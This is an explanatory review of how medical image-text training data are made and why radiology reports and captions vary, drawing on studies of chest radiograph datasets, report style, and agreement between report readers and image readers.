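# Inconsistent Descriptions and Narrow Annotator Pools in Medical Vision-Language Training Data, and What Standardisation Can Do

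## How medical image-text training data are made

A medical vision-language model learns from medical images and text together so that it can match an image to a description, write a description or answer questions about an image. Developers train it on image-text pairs, each made up of a medical image, or a study of several images from the same examination, and the report or caption that somebody wrote about it. Clinicians differ in what they mention, how finely they describe it and which words they use, and their text is most of what the model has to learn from.

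Much of the public data comes from chest radiography, so a chest radiograph is a good example to follow from the scanner to the training set.

### From the scan to the training pair

Suppose a patient comes to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with a cough and a fever. The emergency physician orders a chest radiograph and writes down why. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the request should include the relevant signs and symptoms, and a specific question can help. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), a clear question may let the radiologist name a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. Two similar images can therefore have different reports if the physicians who ordered them asked different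 questions.

The radiologist views the images at a workstation, alongside any earlier ones and a short note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination. The radiologist then dictates the report, and voice-recognition software transcribes it. The parts that matter most for training are the Findings, which list what the radiologist saw, and the Impression, which gives the conclusion. For this patient, the Findings might mention a patchy opacity in the right lower lobe, a normal heart and no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the Impression might read "right lower lobe pneumonia". The American College of Radiology suggests giving a specific diagnosis in the Impression where possible. Its entry on the Findings is a single sentence about using appropriate terminology and doesn't list the structures to cover.

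In *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe how they turned such reports into the dataset of the same name. They searched the hospital's records for patients who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest radiographs and reports from the same years. They kept the text the radiologist dictated but cut the administrative header and the clinical information that the software had imported from the patient's record, so the image-text pairs lack some of what the radiologist knew while dictating.

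The next step is de-identification, the removal of anything that could identify the patient. Johnson and colleagues replaced names, dates and similar strings in the reports with three underscores, and blacked out identifying text in the images. A manual check of 2,238 reports found that their software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words. Other teams used different methods, which affected the text differently. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, replaced real identifiers with invented ones, so that any they had missed would be hard to spot. The work took a year and 25 to 30 annotators. In the older IU X-ray collection from Indiana, the software sometimes deleted clinical words too. Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, in *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, quote a report with "stable blunting of the left costophrenic XXXX",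 where the missing word is clearly "angle". In other reports they could not tell which words were missing, and left the passage uncoded.

The text in a finished pair may still describe things the image does not show. A study often has a frontal and a lateral view but only one report, so a developer who trains on the frontal view alone may pair it with a sentence about something visible only in the lateral view. Words like "stable" also refer to an earlier image, which may not be in the pair.

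### Using the report as text or as labels

Developers who train on the text of radiology reports have to choose which parts to use. Chambon and colleagues found that Stanford's radiologists had not used section names consistently. Of the 187,711 reports in CheXpert Plus, 187,575 have an Impression and only 47,328 have a Findings section, partly because the team had concentrated on reports with detailed Impressions. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report-writing models, locates the sections of MIMIC-CXR reports by keyword. *RadEval* (2025), a framework for scoring generated reports, drops any report that lacks a Findings or Impression section. Each of these choices changes which radiologists' habits a model is trained on or tested against.

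Others convert the report into labels, using a program called a labeller that marks each of 14 items, such as pneumonia or fracture, as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The last category is by far the largest for most items. In CheXpert Plus, the reports for 79% of images don't mention cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and for fracture the figure is 95%. A simple classifier needs a yes or a no, so someone has to decide how to count the items that aren't mentioned. Chambon and colleagues counted them as a no when they tested their labels. This is often right, since radiologists don't list every disease a patient lacks, but it produces a wrong label whenever a report omits a visible abnormality.

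Labels can also come from people. In *PadChest*, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 images, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest (Bustos, 2019).

### Who writes the text

The first of three main sources is routine reports, which radiologists write for the colleague who will treat the patient. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus each draw on a single institution. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance on single-hospital chest collections among the field's main weaknesses. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *ReXGradient-160K*, gathered reports from 79 sites, all in the United States. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort each report into four sections and removed cases with a missing section, so the collection is tidier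 than the original reports.

The second source is captions from papers and textbooks. The researchers and textbook authors who write them usually want to illustrate a point and have no duty to describe the rest of the image. For *ROCOv2*, Rückert, Bloch and colleagues (2024) collected 79,789 radiology images from open-access articles, with captions averaging about 21 words. While curating the set, they found obvious CT images captioned as MRI, and many captions that left out the type of scan or the part of the body. Captions are plentiful, however, and Mehmood and colleagues cite one model, BiomedCLIP, that was trained on 15 million figure-caption pairs.

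The third source is text produced for the dataset itself. For the VQA-RAD collection, which *Advancing Accuracy in Multimodal Medical Tasks Through Bootstrapped Language-Image Pretraining (BioMedBLIP)* uses, clinicians asked natural questions about radiology images and supplied the answers. This is slow, and VQA-RAD has only about 3,500 question-answer pairs. Developers increasingly use software to write the text. The multiple-choice questions in *ReXVQA* (2025) come from a pipeline that uses ReXGradient's reports but not the images. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Lin, Xu and Qin, 2025) describes UniMed, whose developers used language models to turn the class labels of existing datasets into text. A sentence generated from the label "pneumonia" can't contain much more information about the particular image than the label did.

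IU X-ray combines routine reports with codes added by Demner-Fushman and colleagues. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* says the reports came from two hospital systems. A clinician and a medical librarian coded every report independently, compared results and took any remaining disagreements to a third annotator. They also merged synonyms, so that "bone spur", "spurring" and "exostoses" all became "osteophyte", and ended with 177 preferred terms covering 487 expressions. The collection is small and old but still in use. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a 2026 evaluation of a report-writing model, took its 3,000 test cases from it.

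| Collection | Who wrote the text | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists at one Boston hospital | 227,835 reports, 377,110 images | Johnson and colleagues |
| CheXpert Plus | Radiologists at Stanford | 187,711 reports, about 223,000 images | Chambon and colleagues |
| IU X-ray | Radiologists in two Indiana hospital systems | 3,955 reports, 7,470 images | *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* |
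| ReXGradient-160K | Radiologists at 79 US sites | 160,000 reports, 273,004 images | Zhang and colleagues |
| ROCOv2 | Authors of 44,975 journal articles | 79,789 images, each with a caption | Rückert and colleagues |

### Two ways of learning from a pair

In contrastive training, the model has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training pulls an image's numbers towards those of its own text and pushes them away from those of the other texts in the batch, the group of pairs that the model processes together. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is called InfoNCE. For an image x with its own text t it is:

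L = −log [ exp(s(x, t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, tⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity between an image and a text, the sum runs over every text in the batch (t included), and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction is the right text's share of the total. If a batch holds four pairs and all four texts are equally similar to the image, that share is a quarter and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. As the share approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. Developers usually add the same term in the other direction, from text to images. The formula counts every other text in the batch as wrong, including any that would fit the image just as well.

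A contrastive model can find the best existing report for an image but can't write a new one. Report generation needs a model that predicts text word by word from the image and the words so far:

L = −Σₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, x)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each word wₖ that the radiologist used. The target is the report as dictated, even if it is incomplete.

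### Scoring a model

Most of the studies in later sections evaluate models with AUC or F1. If a model gives every radiograph a score for pneumonia, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen radiograph with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating the AUC doesn't require a cut-off score between yes and no.

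F1 does need one, because it works on the model's yes-or-no calls. It combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Demner-Fushman and colleagues tested a program that picks out medical terms from the IU X-ray reports. It found 4,854 correct terms, added 1,766 wrong ones and missed 7,133. Precision was 0.73 and recall 0.40. F1, which is low when either of them is low, was about 0.52.

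Both scores depend on the reference standard, meaning the labels or texts that count as correct. When Chambon and colleagues compared labels extracted from Impressions with the judgement of radiologists who had read only the reports, F1 was 0.93. Against radiologists who had looked only at the images, the same labels scored 0.34. Labels from the Findings scored highest against the image readers, at 0.44. The image test had just 154 cases, and counting unmentioned findings as absent and uncertain ones as present probably lowered the scores somewhat, but those rules alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The labeller extracts what the report says quite well, but what the report says often differs from what the image readers see. A model that scores well against report labels may therefore have learned reporting habits along with the disease.

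### Random error, shared bias and kappa

Annotators make random errors and also share biases, and the two problems need different remedies. A radiologist who overlooks a small effusion at the end of a long shift has made a random error. A colleague would probably have caught it, and such errors tend to average out across several independent readers. A shared bias is common to the whole annotator pool, the group of people who write or label the data. If nobody in a department reports healed rib fractures, a majority vote among its readers will confirm the omission, however many readers take part.

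Something similar seems to have happened with IU X-ray. After the two annotators resolved their differences, they compared their codes with terms that software had suggested and added 342 annotations, mostly for chronic bone changes. Some of these additions may have depended on what counts as a major finding, but the annotators had not identified them by comparing their codes with each other.

The standard measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

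κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two annotators judge whether each of 100 images shows an effusion. Both say yes on 20 images and both say no on 60. Only the first says yes on 15, and only the second on 5. They agree on 80 images, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first annotator says yes on 35% of the images and the second on 25%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes on 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of the images and no on 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875, so chance agreement is 0.575. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

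A kappa of 0.53 is commonly called "moderate", though James warns that such cut-offs are not universal and that kappa is sensitive to how rare a finding is. For comparison, Rückert and colleagues had a radiologist repeat their annotators' work. Kappa was 0.93 for the type of scan and 0.56 for the direction of the X-ray beam, which even experienced readers find hard to tell without context.

Kappa doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If 10 of the 60 images that both annotators called negative do show an effusion, kappa is still 0.53, because it is calculated only from the annotators' labels. If the two had trained together and learned to ignore faint effusions, their kappa might well go up. James argues that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely and amplify the biases they share. Finding such a bias takes evidence from outside the annotator pool. Johnson and colleagues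 list one small collection with such evidence, from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, in which later CT scans confirmed the nodule labels on the 247 radiographs.

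## Studies of report and caption collections: how clinicians' descriptions differ

Two radiologists can see the same things on a chest radiograph, agree on what they mean and still write reports with almost no sentences in common. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), guided by a board-certified radiologist, classify such differences along four dimensions (organisation, completeness, granularity and language), divided into eight axes. They developed this taxonomy for an experiment on scoring, in which rewriting the radiologist's report could change which model ranked first, but it also works as a list of what can vary in training text.

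### Eight ways to vary one report

Take the patient with the cough and fever again, and suppose the radiologist dictated these Findings (the wording is invented):

> There is a 4 cm patchy opacity in the lateral basal segment of the right lower lobe, suspicious for pneumonia. The heart is normal in size. The bones are intact. No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.

Each row below changes the report along one axis and leaves the rest alone.

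| Dimension | Axis | What varies | The same radiograph, reported differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Structure | Headings and lists, or continuous prose | "LUNGS: 4 cm patchy opacity, lateral basal segment of right lower lobe, suspicious for pneumonia. HEART: Normal size. BONES: Intact. PLEURA: No effusion or pneumothorax." |
| Organisation | Section assignment | Which section an item goes in | "Suspicious for pneumonia" moves from the Findings to the Impression |
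| Completeness | Findings scope | Every normal finding, or only the important points | The sentences about the heart and bones disappear |
| Granularity | Anatomical granularity | The substructure, or the whole organ | "4 cm patchy opacity in the right lung" |
| Granularity | Quantitative granularity | Measurements, or adjectives | "Moderate-sized patchy opacity" |
| Language | Terminology | Near-synonyms | "Patchy infiltrate"; "the cardiac silhouette is not enlarged" |
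| Language | Hedging | Different phrases for the same degree of doubt | "Concerning for pneumonia" |
| Language | Negation | Denying an abnormality, or stating that something is normal | "The pleural spaces are clear" |

With two options on each axis, this radiograph could have 256 different reports even if everyone agreed about the image. Fewer would occur in practice because reporting habits are correlated. As Jeong and colleagues point out, a radiologist who leaves out normal findings may also tend to name whole organs.

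They call descriptions "clinically equivalent" if a treating doctor would reach the same diagnosis and make the same decisions from each. This is a looser standard than containing the same information. The doctor will probably treat pneumonia the same way whichever segment of the lung it is in, but a model can't learn the segment from a report that only says "right lung". Changes in language and structure mostly preserve information, while changes in completeness and granularity remove some of it, and it can't be recovered from the text alone. Jeong and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a language model to rewrite reports. It could turn measurements into adjectives, but for the vast majority of reports it couldn't do the reverse without inventing numbers. Changes in section assignment keep the information in the full report, but a developer who trains only on the Findings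 leaves out what the radiologist put in the Impression.

The taxonomy leaves out real disagreement. The hedging axis covers only cases where both radiologists are equally sure, and none of the eight axes covers the error of overlooking the opacity altogether. The taxonomy also includes no estimates of how often radiologists differ along each axis.

### Thirty thousand emergency reports

Researchers measure how much real reports vary by analysing the text of existing ones. These studies can show that reports differ and which factors the differences correlate with, such as the writer, the time of day or the type of scan. However, each examination normally has only one report, so the studies can't show whether a second radiologist would have described the same image differently. They also don't train an image model, so they can't show whether the variation harms one.

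Crombé, Seux and colleagues (2022), in *What Influences the Way Radiologists Express Themselves in Their Reports?*, studied 30,227 CT and MRI reports by 165 radiologists from the six months before the Covid-19 pandemic. The radiologists worked for IMADIS, a French company that read emergency scans remotely for 61 hospitals. Each report covered one body region and had at least one abnormal finding. The researchers excluded normal examinations because radiologists could insert a ready-made report for those.

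They measured eleven features of the results section, which corresponds to the Findings: the number of words, very common words such as "the", remaining words, distinct remaining words, sentences, negative phrases and question marks; the average number of words per sentence; and three dictionary scores for uncertainty, surprise and positive or negative tone. The results sections averaged 97 words, with a standard deviation of 39, and ranged from 11 to 508 words.

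Many of these measures are correlated, since a longer report has more of nearly everything. Crombé and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis to combine overlapping variables into a smaller number of new ones. The first component mostly reflects length and range of vocabulary and accounts for 47.2% of the variance. The second (14.6%) combines sentence length, negation and tone, and the third (9.4%) combines tone, questions and doubt. They write in their abstract that these three components capture 93.7% of the variance, but in their results three capture 71.3% and six capture 93.7%.

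Word counts give a better feel for the size of the differences:

| Comparison | Average number of words |
|---|---|
| Vascular, abdominopelvic and musculoskeletal examinations | 127, 105 and 54 |
| Extreme emergencies and all others | 117 and 96 |
| Women and men radiologists | 106 and 94 |
| Radiologists outside and within their own specialty | 90 and 80 |
| MRI and CT | 104 and 97 |
| Junior and senior radiologists | 97 and 96 |

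Report length depends most on the body region. Radiologists go through the many organs in an abdominal scan one by one, but in musculoskeletal reports they tend to go straight to the injury. Much of the variation in length therefore comes from the type of examination rather than personal style.

The gap between women and men is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. The gap remained when Crombé and colleagues analysed all the factors together. However, their tests treated every report as a separate observation, and only 50 of the radiologists were women, each of whom could have written hundreds of reports. A few unusually wordy women could therefore account for a good part of the gap.

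Crombé and colleagues could assess the effect of specialty in 15,143 examinations of regions that belong to a single specialty, but a senior radiologist's specialty matched the region in only 1,125 of them. Radiologists outside their specialty wrote ten more words on average, but specialty had no overall effect on the length component once the analysis included the type of examination and the other factors (P = 0.89). Specialty still interacted with the type of examination, so it may matter for some regions.

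Workload had almost no effect on report length. The number of abnormal examinations that all the radiologists together reported within an hour before or after each report had a correlation of 0.014 with the length component. That explains 0.02% of the variation in rank, and it was statistically significant only because there were so many reports. The number of examinations a radiologist had already read during the shift had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.06, meaning that reports got a little shorter as radiologists read more examinations. Reports were longest between 6 p.m. and midnight and shortest between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation on the length component. IMADIS works daytime hours mostly at weekends, when reports were shorter anyway, so the effects of the hour and the day are hard to separate.

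Tiredness may still change reports where working conditions differ from those at IMADIS, which plans breaks, provides rest rooms and keeps telephone calls away from most of its radiologists. *Weakly Supervised Fine-grained Span-Level Framework for Chinese Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2025) describes an earlier study of proofreading data that used similarity between reports as a sign of fatigue among residents (doctors in specialist training). Similarity fell as the residents worked longer on day and weekend shifts.

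All of this variation occurred within a shared layout. Every IMADIS report has a title, an indication, a protocol, results and a conclusion, and the study included only reports with all five parts filled in. The layout specifies where the results go, but not which organs to mention or how much detail to give about them. Consistent headings in training data are therefore weak evidence that the text beneath them is consistent.

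The study measures report length much better than it measures uncertainty. Its uncertainty dictionary, compiled by six senior radiologists, gives all 238 words the same weight, so "may represent" counts the same as "almost certainly represents". Chest reports had the most words expressing uncertainty, 1.6 per report against 1.0 for other examinations. Crombé and colleagues attribute this to lung findings that fit several diseases. That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that hedging in chest reports is typical of radiology. None of the eleven measures records which structures a radiologist mentioned, so the study provides little evidence about completeness as Jeong and colleagues use the term.

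### Reports that answer a single question

Some of the French variation came from mixing body regions and clinical questions. *Evaluating Report Text Variation and Informativeness* (2018) avoids most of this mixing by covering only chest CT examinations done under the protocol for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It includes 1,133 consecutive examinations that one emergency department ordered in 2016.

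Length still varied widely in both the Findings and the Impression, and the diagnosis explained very little of this variation. Radiology Business' *Can machine learning accurately interpret free-text CT exams?* gives a median combined length for the two sections of 1,170 characters when there was an embolism and 1,544 when there wasn't. The negative reports may be longer because radiologists who find no clot go on to look for another explanation, but the study didn't test this.

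Of 2,296 distinct words, 896 appeared in the Impression of only one report. Nearly any large body of text has many words that occur once, and rare diagnoses need rare words, so this is not in itself a sign of disorder. The radiologists seldom used the words "diagnostic" and "quality", which ranked 632nd and 675th according to Radiology Business, even though problems with the contrast agent are common in these scans and sometimes make a diagnosis impossible. Such reports therefore give a model few explicit statements to learn from about whether a scan was good enough to answer the question.

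The researchers then used commercial text-mining software to produce rules for reading the diagnosis from the text. The rules found every embolism and misclassified only 3% of reports overall, but just 73% of the reports they marked as positive described an embolism. About 8% of the patients had an embolism, so in 1,000 such reports the rules would correctly mark 80 as positive and wrongly mark about 30 more. If a developer used the rules to label images, the negative labels would be correct, but more than a quarter of the positive labels would be wrong.

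It is hard to say how much of this is the fault of the reports. The study attributes it to free text, but it had no structured reports to compare, and text-mining rules from 2018 are weak by current standards. The labels that Chambon and colleagues extracted from the Impressions in CheXpert Plus agreed far better with radiologists who had read the same reports. Misreading is becoming less of a problem as software improves, but better software can't recover what the radiologist never wrote down.

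### Captions from papers, videos and social media

Captions also omit more basic information, such as the type of scan or the body region. Rückert and colleagues found the faults in ROCOv2 when their annotators and a radiologist sorted its images by type of scan and, for X-rays, by body region and direction. Besides the CT images captioned as MRI and the captions with no type of scan, they found CT images captioned as PET/CT because a combined scanner had taken them. In series of follow-up images, the later captions generally did not give the body region, presumably because a reader of the article would already know it. Very rarely, an image had the caption of a different image, sometimes from another publication.

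Rückert and colleagues don't report how common any of these faults is, but they judged the gaps serious enough to add the type of scan by hand for every image and the body region for every X-ray. A specialist could already infer some of this information from the captions, since "T2 weighted" implies MRI and cholangiography, which shows the bile ducts, implies the abdomen. A model has to learn such implications from other examples.

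The captions also vary greatly in detail, ranging from one word to 848. When Rückert and colleagues extracted medical concepts from the captions, they left out many qualifying terms, explaining that caption writers use them in highly individual ways. This helps with the concept labels, but a model trained on the captions themselves is still exposed to the qualifiers.

Most of the captions in Quilt-1M, a large pathology collection, started as speech. *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation* (2025) traces 802,144 of its 1,017,708 image-caption pairs to educational YouTube videos and another 133,511 to Twitter posts. Speech recognition has trouble with medical terms, and a lecturer may be talking about something other than the image on the screen. A later clean-up cut the collection to 232,039 pairs by removing poor images and images with narrators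 or overlaid text, but it did not check the wording of the captions.

Dermatology also lacks a consistent vocabulary. Dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifying lens, has two competing sets of terms, one metaphoric and one descriptive, according to *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*. A consensus in 2016 proposed 31 standard features. Diagnoses vary too. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged four public skin collections that used more than 6,000 different names or codes for conditions, at different levels of detail. They had a language model sort these into nine broad categories. They warn that extracting features from captions, like labelling reports, risks treating features that aren't mentioned as absent.

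They left out a fifth collection, Derm1M, because its captions are too repetitive, which is nearly the opposite problem. Of its 423,016 captions, 378,678 appear at least twice word for word, and one appears 2,945 times. These captions are consistent, but a text attached to 2,945 images can't describe what is particular to any of them. Standardisation that made captions consistent by reusing the same text across images would make the training data worse.

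### Separating the writer from the image

Groups of reports that differ in style often come from different patients too. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (Li, Renner and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,000 CheXpert Plus reports into five clusters, which differed in disease as well as style. The skin collections have the same problem. In DermaCon-IN, from outpatient clinics in South India, no image is labelled "blue" or "sclerosis" (hardened skin). Wermelinger and colleagues can't tell from the labels whether the clinics saw no such lesions or the annotators didn't mark them.

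Reports also differ between hospitals. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* uses reports from Catania in Italy and from Radboudumc, a Dutch hospital, to train models on images of tissue. Pathologists in Catania typed their reports, while those at Radboudumc dictated theirs to speech-recognition software. More seriously for training, the diagnosis in a Catania report refers to one slide, while at Radboudumc it refers to the whole block of images that the slide comes from. A Radboudumc report may therefore mention a tumour that isn't on the slide it is paired with, even if the pathologist described everything correctly.

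One study does keep the images the same. In the UK's quality scheme for liver pathology, participants receive the same 12 cases in each round and describe them in their own words. Callaghan, Freimane and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy and expertise*, analysed 18,484 answers by 159 pathologists from 2011 to 2020. The average description of the tissue grew from 21 words to 47. They measured variety of wording with Shannon entropy:

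H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text that a word w makes up. Entropy rises as a text uses more words and uses them more evenly. After adjusting for length and for differences between participants, Callaghan and colleagues found that entropy rose by 0.0128 bits per round. Over the 18 steps from the first round to the last, that adds up to 0.23 bits, the same increase as going from 100 equally common words to about 117.

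The cases changed from round to round, so harder cases could explain some of the rise. High entropy also doesn't always mean inconsistency. It was high for metastases, probably because these come from many different organs. Although every participant saw the same slides, the published figures mostly track change over time and don't show how much two pathologists differed on one slide. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a fixed set of old reports may miss such changes in language, which is a reasonable concern, but they didn't train a model to test it.

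*Text mining-based measurement of precision of polysomnographic reports as basis for intervention* goes further in separating the writer's effect on a report from the patient's. In these reports on overnight sleep recordings, differences between the technicians and physicians who wrote them introduced twice as much variation as the diagnostic information did. That ratio may not apply to imaging reports, because they describe pictures and sleep reports do not.

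Thyroid ultrasound allows a simpler check because every nodule has a size, a shape, a margin, a composition (solid or fluid) and an echogenicity (how bright it looks). If a report doesn't give a nodule's shape, the omission is due to the writer rather than the image. *Malignancy risk of thyroid nodules* covers 344 consecutive patients in Portugal who had an ultrasound in 2019, and *American College of Radiology Thyroid Imaging Reporting and Data System standardises reporting* includes 65 reports written before a standard vocabulary was introduced.

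| Feature of the nodule | Described in Portugal | Described in the 65 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 100% | 81.5% |
| Composition | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| Echogenicity | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Margin | 25.0% | 52.3% |
| Shape | 8.1% | 30.8% |
| Echogenic foci (bright spots) | 20.9% | 44.6% |

Doctors use all six features to judge the risk of cancer, yet only 21.8% of the Portuguese reports described at least four. One group of radiologists mentioned the margin twice as often as the other. A model trained on either set would learn much about size and very little about shape. Reports that don't mention the bright spots are harder to interpret, because the radiologist may have looked and found none, or may not have commented on spots that were there.

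## Reader studies: what reports leave out and how annotators disagree

Researchers can find out what a report omits by asking radiologists who haven't read it to examine the image, then comparing their findings with the report. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) did this with 1,000 chest radiograph studies, most of them abnormal according to their reports. One group of radiologists labelled the images and another labelled the reports. Both looked for four things: any abnormality, an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air) and foreign bodies or medical devices.

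The report readers called 239 studies normal that the image readers called abnormal, and called 194 abnormal in which the image readers found no abnormality. With the image labels as the reference standard, F1 for "any abnormality" was 0.69, but both groups called about 70% of the studies abnormal, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published counts imply that they agreed on 567 studies, compared with about 583 expected by chance, so kappa is roughly −0.04. The image readers found an abnormality in 75% of the studies with a normal report and in 72% of those with an abnormal one.

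The image readers marked some findings more often than the report readers and others less often. They marked an enlarged heart in 121 studies, compared with 37 for the report readers. For devices, the counts were 186 and 81, and nearly every device mentioned in a report was visible on the image. The image readers marked consolidation less often, with 143 cases compared with 257 from the reports.

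*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* gives almost the opposite result. Labels from the original reports agreed with the majority view of three radiologists on 98% of 1,344 radiographs (kappa 0.97). The task was only to separate normal from abnormal, and the individual readers also agreed closely with one another (kappa about 0.90), so the images were probably fairly clear-cut. Olatunji and colleagues, by contrast, describe their set as challenging. Neither study's figure is a reliable estimate of how often report labels are wrong in general.

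### Agreement by condition

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) made the comparison for more conditions, using 500 studies from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists labelled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote became the reference standard. Another radiologist labelled the Impressions without seeing the images. Kappa and F1 are ranges because some Impressions were hedged. The lower figure counts every uncertain label as a disagreement with the image readers, and the higher one counts it as an agreement.

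| Condition | Kappa | F1 | On image, not in report | In report, not on image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 11 | 65 |
| Lung opacity | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.68 to 0.69 | 100 | 50 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.34 to 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 26 | 49 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | 101 | 15 |
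| No finding | 0.29 | 0.38 | 38 | 40 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | −0.01 to 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.60 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a wide central shadow) | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 223 | 5 |

The worst result, for enlarged cardiomediastinum, is mostly an artefact of the labelling instructions. The report reader had to mark only the most specific condition, so a report of cardiomegaly left the broader label blank, and blanks counted as negative. The image readers marked every condition separately. The same rule inflates the count for lung opacity.

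Using only the Impression also made the reports look less complete than they were, since radiologists may mention an enlarged heart in the Findings and not repeat it. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by checking both sections of CheXpert reports against the readings of two radiologists. The reports still didn't mention 16 of 142 effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). These rates may be somewhat high because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable. The sample of 32 enlarged hearts is also small.

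Image labels and report labels could also differ because the people reading the images had different standards from the people reading the reports. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had the same two radiologists label both the images and the reports of 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative on the images.

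The two radiologists agreed closely about what the reports meant, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.94 on the four most common conditions, so misread reports are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the reports and the images. They agreed less about the images, where kappa ranged from 0.67 for effusion down to 0.15 for atelectasis, and this makes some of the omission rates less reliable. For example, three-quarters of the atelectasis on the images was missing from the reports, but the radiologists barely agreed on which images showed it.

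### Why the report and the image disagree

Much of what reports leave out depends on why the scan was ordered. In intensive care, doctors often order a chest radiograph to check a tube or follow a known problem, and the patient may have one every day. According to Jain and colleagues, radiologists reading such a series don't consistently mention an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) unless something important has changed. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements gave this as the reason for one missing cardiomegaly label.

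Olatunji and colleagues attribute the overwhelming majority of the disagreements they found to findings that wouldn't affect the patient's care, such as old staples, unchanged abnormalities and age-related wear in the spine. Two radiologists reached this view by reviewing selected cases, and the paper doesn't count the disagreements by cause. But this explanation fits the figures for devices, which the image readers marked more than twice as often.

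Omissions of this kind don't average out, because they depend on the patient. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by comparing images of reported and unreported cases. The two groups differed by more than chance would explain for cardiomegaly, but the researchers found no difference for effusion or atelectasis. Jain and colleagues found that the odds of an image showing a support device were only 0.28 times as high when the Impression mentioned atelectasis. They attribute this to patients with devices often being in intensive care, where radiologists have more pressing things to report. If they are right, a model could learn that patients with support devices rarely have atelectasis, when in fact radiologists rarely mention it in these patients.

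Earlier scans have the opposite effect, leading radiologists to report findings that other readers can't see. A radiologist who saw a large effusion yesterday may write "trace residual effusion" today, while a reader with only today's image sees too little fluid to call it an effusion. Jain and colleagues say this partly explains the 65 effusions and 49 cases of oedema that were in the reports but not on the images. The reports may well be right in these cases, but the evidence is in an earlier image that the training pair may not include.

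Clinical context matters most for findings that need interpretation. Fytas and colleagues found that 63% of the consolidation in the Cambridge reports was missing from the image labels. Their senior radiologist noted that many disagreements came from reading the images without the clinical history. A reader who doesn't know whether the patient has an infection, fluid overload or bleeding may use the broader term "lung opacity" for a white area that the report calls consolidation. For consolidation, kappa was 0.94 between the two report readers but only about 0.22 between reports and images.

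Hedged wording is another problem. One Impression described an opacity that "could represent atelectasis versus consolidation". In Jain and colleagues' comparison, kappa for atelectasis is either no better than chance or close to 0.5, depending on how such phrases are counted. Labelling them yes or no removes the radiologist's doubt from the training data. Some disagreements also come from plain mistakes, such as a report that failed to mention an effusion.

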